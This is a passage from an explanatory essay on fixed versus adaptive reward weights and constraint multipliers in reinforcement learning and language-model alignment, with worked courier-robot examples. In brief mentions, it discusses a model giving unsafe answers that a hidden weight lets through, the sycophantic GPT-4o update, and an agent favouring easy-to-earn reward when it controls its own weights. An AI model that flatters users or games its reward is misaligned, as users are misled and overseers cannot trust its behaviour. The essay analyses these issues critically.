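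At the new site, a robot whose λ stayed at 6.25 would cross the yard every round and break 2.5 items, five times the limit. A frozen λ is a fixed weight and has the same problem as one the designer picked by hand. The table shows what happens if λ keeps changing.

| Round | λ at the start | Route | Items broken | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | Yard | 2.5 | +4 |
| 2 | 10.25 | Yard | 2.5 | +4 |
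| 3 | 14.25 | Yard | 2.5 | +4 |
| 4 | 18.25 | Yard | 2.5 | +4 |
| 5 | 22.25 | Walkway | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 21.45 | Yard | 2.5 | +4 |
| 7 | 25.45 | Walkway | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The robot then settles into crossing the yard once every six rounds, which averages 0.5 items. So the rule brings the robot back within the limit, but only after it has broken ten items in its first four rounds.

The company may not like this result either, because at its own rate of 30 minutes per item, a trip across the yard is worth 20 minutes less than one by the walkway. A limit of 0.1 would eventually stop the trips across the yard, but at the training site it would allow the ramp in only half the rounds. A limit chosen for one site can therefore be wrong at another, just as a weight can.

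### The case for stating limits

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that nobody wants to trade away. A weight that works for one task may fail on another, but they expect a limit to transfer more naturally because it has the same units as the quantity it limits. In the courier example, a limit of 0.5 items meant the same thing at both sites, while the multiplier needed to enforce it rose from about 6 to about 22. But if the new site had ten times as many parcels per round, the same limit would be ten times as strict, and somebody would have to notice that the limit should be set per parcel.

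Their experiments test only how easily each method hits a stated target on a single task, not how well it transfers. In one, a classifier's average predicted probability for a certain class had to be at least 70%. The team tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as values of η. None of the fixed weights hit the target, but 15 of the values of η did. The classifier reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% under the fixed weight that came closest. The team acknowledges that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

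Another task was to train a neural network that uses only half of its parameters. Finding an acceptable fixed trade-off weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one.

For hidden weights, I think their point about accountability matters more than the saving in training runs. Suppose a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe answers but enforces this with a weight. Training may then produce a model that gives a few unsafe answers because they make it slightly more helpful. Lowering the weight allows more of them, yet the change "passes for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of training settings. If the developer instead raises a stated limit on unsafe answers from 0% to 1%, anyone who reads it can see the change and check the model's answers against the new limit.

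Ramirez and colleagues also caution that a model that meets its limit on the training data may exceed it on new data. They reply that fixed penalties generalise no better. That is a fair defence of constraints against penalties, but training under a constraint still doesn't by itself deal with changed conditions.

Multipliers can also oscillate or diverge. On the concave example that no fixed weight could solve, the multiplier method found the right answer, but only with damped updates. A multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning, because it often means that no policy can meet the limit. Ramirez and colleagues would keep the penalty where people have a preference but no clear threshold, which may well be the case with the company's dislike of breakages.

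### Language models with a limit on harm

The best-known use of multipliers in language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained one model to score answers for helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score them for harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a threshold, and a multiplier is adjusted during the same training.

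*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF and many similar methods limit the average harm score because a limit on every possible answer is hard to enforce with neural networks. Harm scores in this setup can be negative, so low scores can offset high ones. With a threshold of 0, one answer scoring 9 and nine scoring −1 meet the limit exactly, although the one answer may do serious damage.

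Later work changes different parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to enforcing the constraint with a fixed penalty.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. One version samples several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the helpfulness score and c the harm score. They prove that average harm under the method's target policy never increases as λ rises, so they can find the right value by binary search on a small calibration set of prompts. λ then stays fixed. In their tests, LARA improved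 the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the version that samples whole answers came close to methods that retrain the model.

The target policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times e^((r − λc)/β). The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the original model.

An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed λ can fail. Suppose β is 1 and every prompt has two equally likely answers, one harmful with a cost of 1 and one safe with a cost of 0. On the calibration prompts, the harmful answer scores 2 points higher for helpfulness, so its odds are e^(2 − λ). To keep harmful answers to 10%, λ has to be about 4.2. Users then ask questions where the harmful answer scores 4 points higher. Its odds rise to e^(−0.2), and the share of harmful answers rises from 10% to 45%.

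The developer stated a sensible limit and calibrated λ correctly, yet λ became a hidden weight that was too low for the new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may be sensitive to such a mismatch and suggest bootstrapping, or repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts. This can show how much λ depends on which prompts were in the set, but it can't add kinds of prompts that the set lacks.

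### Multipliers that vary or keep moving

Using a single multiplier for many limits also applies the same penalty everywhere, and a limit on total cost over a run doesn't make each state safe, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A network can instead give each state its own multiplier, so a car's multiplier could be high outside a school and low on an empty road. In a state unlike any in training, however, the network's multiplier is an extrapolation, much like any other learned weight.

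*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) updates such a network while a physical robot collects data. People intervene when the robot needs correcting, and the constraint limits how far its behaviour may depart from theirs. It allows larger departures where their corrections vary more. This brings the adjustment closer to real use, but the robot is still in training and someone has to be there to intervene.

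*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the current multiplier, λ, to the policy's input state and updates it by the usual rule as the agent acts. The policy learns how to behave under different values of λ. In principle, its network could stop learning while λ kept adjusting to new conditions, which is what the courier needed at its new site. A person or sensor would still have to count the broken items. The policy would also need to have learned what to do when λ reaches 22, a value that the training site did not require.

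### Choosing the weights after training

A person could adjust the weights instead. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) train one network to act well under any weighted sum of its objectives. In their example of a virtual assistant, a user who asks about the weather might put a weight of 0.7 on success and 0.3 on brevity, while a driver who wants directions might put 0.5 on each.

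The network takes the chosen weights as an input and estimates a separate return for each objective. Training reuses each past experience with many different weights. Yang and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Abels and colleagues, whose updates for one set of weights can't use a good solution found under another. The newer method looks for the best known solution across all the weights it samples. Yang and colleagues report about a twofold average improvement on the video game Super Mario Bros. with random preferences.

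After training, a person can set the weights, or the agent can infer them on a new task from a few attempts. The agent infers them from the new task's scalar rewards, so someone has to supply a reward that already contains the right trade-off. If the trade-off in that reward is wrong, the agent will infer the wrong weights.

Setting the weights by hand works if someone knows that conditions have changed and what the new weights should be. A manager who raises the courier's weight from 20 to 30 on arrival keeps it out of the yard from the first round. But the manager could not have learned to do this at the old site, where the courier took the ramp under either weight. The network also has to generalize to the new site, and the multi-objective agents that Teoh and colleagues tested in varied environments generalized poorly on most tasks.

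Yang and colleagues' network also learns only the policies that are best for some set of weights, so an operator can't use it to apply a rule such as a limit on flood days each season. Such a rule requires a non-linear utility function (one that isn't a weighted sum).

### Agents that need rewards in use

Such non-linear utilities have a practical drawback. An ordinary trained agent can follow its policy in a stable environment without receiving any more rewards. According to Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, this isn't generally true of agents with non-linear utilities. Such an agent generally needs its state to include running totals of its rewards (an "augmented state"), and it can't update those totals without further rewards.

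Their example has two objectives, and the utility is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives the agent either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. On the second step, the agent adds 4 to one objective of its choice. If it knows what it received first, it always finishes with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. Otherwise, it picks the wrong objective half the time, and its average utility is 2.

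Rewards are easy to provide in a video game or in online trading. They are harder to provide for a physical robot, because researchers may need thermal cameras, motion sensors or a simulator's internal variables to calculate them during training. Researchers can normally remove this equipment before deployment, but a robot that depends on running totals of its rewards has to keep it. A faulty reward sensor can then make the robot act wrongly even when it perceives its surroundings correctly.

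Vamplew and Foale propose substituting a learned model that predicts the rewards. In the example, this model would predict the average of (2, 2) for the first step, which doesn't help the agent choose. Suppose the agent can also take another path that always gives (3, 3). With real rewards, the uncertain path is better because its utility is 4. With predicted rewards, its utility averages only 2, so the other path, with a utility of 3, is better. They therefore advise developers to train with predicted rewards from the start if real ones won't be available once the agent is in use.

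But the prediction model learned from the training environment, so its errors may grow when conditions change. Some agents avoid this problem, for example in fully predictable environments, where the totals can be worked out from the state. But any multiplier that keeps adjusting during use also needs someone to measure violations, because it can't respond to them otherwise.

### Weights driven by training progress

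Other methods adjust the weights automatically during training, based on how learning is going. *APEX* (2026) trains an image-generating model on four objectives. It gives an objective more weight when training can currently change it strongly, it conflicts little with the others, and it is still far from an estimated maximum. At the default setting, the largest weight is at most about 7.4 times the smallest. The table compares the results with those of equal fixed weights.

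| | Legible text | Human preference | Image quality | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| Changing weights | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

The changing weights improved three scores but reduced accuracy on text. That trade-off may suit someone who wants a landscape, but not someone who wants a road sign, and none of the three influences on the weights measures which of these users the model serves. The results also come from single training runs, and the comparison doesn't include other fixed weights, which might have done as well.

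The changing weights score 10.9 times higher on the headline measure, which multiplies the four improvements together. This measure also builds in a trade-off, since doubling the improvement on one objective makes up for halving it on another, regardless of how much the user values each.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, adjust weights while training language models on open-ended questions. Another language model scores each answer on a list of criteria, and each criterion's weight changes roughly as follows:

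new weight ∝ original weight × (1 − P)²

where P, between 0 and 1, estimates how fully the model's better answers already satisfy the criterion. Suppose fluency and following instructions start with equal weights, with P at 0.9 for fluency and 0.5 for instructions. Following instructions then counts 0.25/0.01 = 25 times as much. If its P later rises to 0.8, it counts only four times as much.

The team tested this on three models and six benchmarks. The better of two variants beat every fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points over the strongest one. When they calculated the weights once and froze them, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, which is about what equal fixed weights achieved. So continuing to adjust the weights seems to matter for learning.

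This kind of adjustment could even harm safety. Suppose one criterion is avoiding dangerous advice, but the training questions rarely invite any. The model easily reaches a P of 0.95 on it, so the criterion's weight shrinks to a 400th of its original value before rescaling. A criterion for following instructions, with a P of 0.5, keeps a quarter of its weight and counts a hundred times as much. The safety weight can't recover when users later ask harder questions, because the adjustment ends with training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues don't test such a case, but a weight that depends on room for improvement reflects what the model still gets wrong in training, which may be quite different from what would do the most harm elsewhere.

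### A weight driven by risk

For the two-wheeled robot, the reward weight on balance depends on the robot's tilt, which tracks danger more closely than training progress does. But Huang and colleagues use this weight only to calculate rewards during training. The finished controller turns sensor readings directly into wheel movements, without calculating any weight.

The learned behaviour carried over to a physical robot, which reached its goal in about 95% of runs without further training. The training simulation had included delays, sensor noise and varied physics. The result suggests that behaviour learned with a state-dependent weight can survive some change in conditions. But the same tilt could be more dangerous on a slippery floor, where the formula would give balance no extra weight. The researchers note that the formula also leaves out how fast the robot is tipping and how close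 it is to an obstacle, and they give no formal safety guarantee.

They also let the robot learn the weight. In one version, the policy controlled the mix of balance and navigation rewards. The robot ran out of time in every evaluation run and made almost no progress towards the goal. A more structured version, which adjusted the policy's choice according to the state, succeeded in 57% of runs on the fixed map and 74% on the hardest one, well below the preset formula on both.

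The paper doesn't establish why the first version failed. The robot may have learned to favour balance because it could earn that reward by standing still. An agent that controls the weights in its own reward has an incentive to favour whatever is easiest to earn, so the evidence for changing the weights probably has to come from outside the agent.

### Rewards that users correct

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both argued in 2021 that a scalar reward is enough, have proposed one such outside source. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system builds a reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback on the results then changes which measurements the system uses and how it combines them. The agent still maximises a single number, but the trade-offs between measurements can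 change.

Adjusting weights in response to user feedback addresses hidden weights more directly than adjusting them by training progress. If an agent raised someone's step count by ruining their sleep, the user could complain and the system could give sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton hope such feedback can gradually correct a bad reward before it does great damage, and they accept that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

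The proposal relies on users noticing the harm and objecting to it. But users may like the harmful behaviour. The new reward signal in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came from users' ratings, and people often like flattery. The harm may also fall on people other than the users. A customer who receives parcels quickly has no reason to complain about a courier robot that blocks the pavement for everyone else.

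### What adaptation costs

Most of these corrections start only after something has gone wrong. The courier robot broke ten items before its multiplier λ was high enough to send it to the walkway. A larger η would speed this up, and with η = 8 a single trip across the yard would be enough. But λ would then swing more widely, and the first breakages would still happen.

Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose the limit for a fleet of cars is one fatal crash per million trips, and a change in conditions makes them ten times as likely as the limit allows. The first crash would come after 100,000 trips on average. Until then the fleet would record no crashes, so λ would stay at zero or keep falling while the cars were far too dangerous. A designer could limit something more frequent, such as near misses, but the protection would depend on how well near misses predict crashes in the new conditions.

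Someone still fixes the adjustment rule in advance by deciding what counts as a violation, where the limit is and how fast λ changes. If the courier's rule counts broken items but not blocked fire exits, no value of λ will keep the exits clear. The argument about hidden weights therefore also applies to the rule, although outsiders can question a limit in plain units more easily than a weight.

Selectable weights also give more people the chance to misuse them. A manager who is behind schedule could lower the courier's weight on breakages to 5 and send it up the stairs. A network trained on every possible weighting also includes policies that give safety zero weight, and anyone who can change the setting can select one. The designer can make misuse harder by restricting the range or requiring a second person's approval, but this may also prevent an honest operator from responding to conditions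 the designer didn't expect. Developers can choose bad fixed weights too, but those are at least in place when somebody tests the system.

Testing is harder when weights change after deployment. A robot that an auditor approves in March may behave differently in June, even if nobody has retrained it. The auditor would need to test the policy across the range of weights it might use, and to see a log of the weights and the measurements that changed them. A stated limit makes this easier because the auditor can compare it with the measured violations. Weights driven by training progress have no such limit to check.

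Adaptation therefore seems best suited to harms that are frequent, minor and easy to measure, such as broken parcels. The company can still reduce the early damage by starting cautiously. If it resets λ to 50 whenever it moves the robot and keeps η at 2, the robot takes the walkway for 36 rounds at the new site before it first tries the yard. The robot loses some time if the yard turns out to be worthwhile, but somebody has a chance to inspect the yard first.
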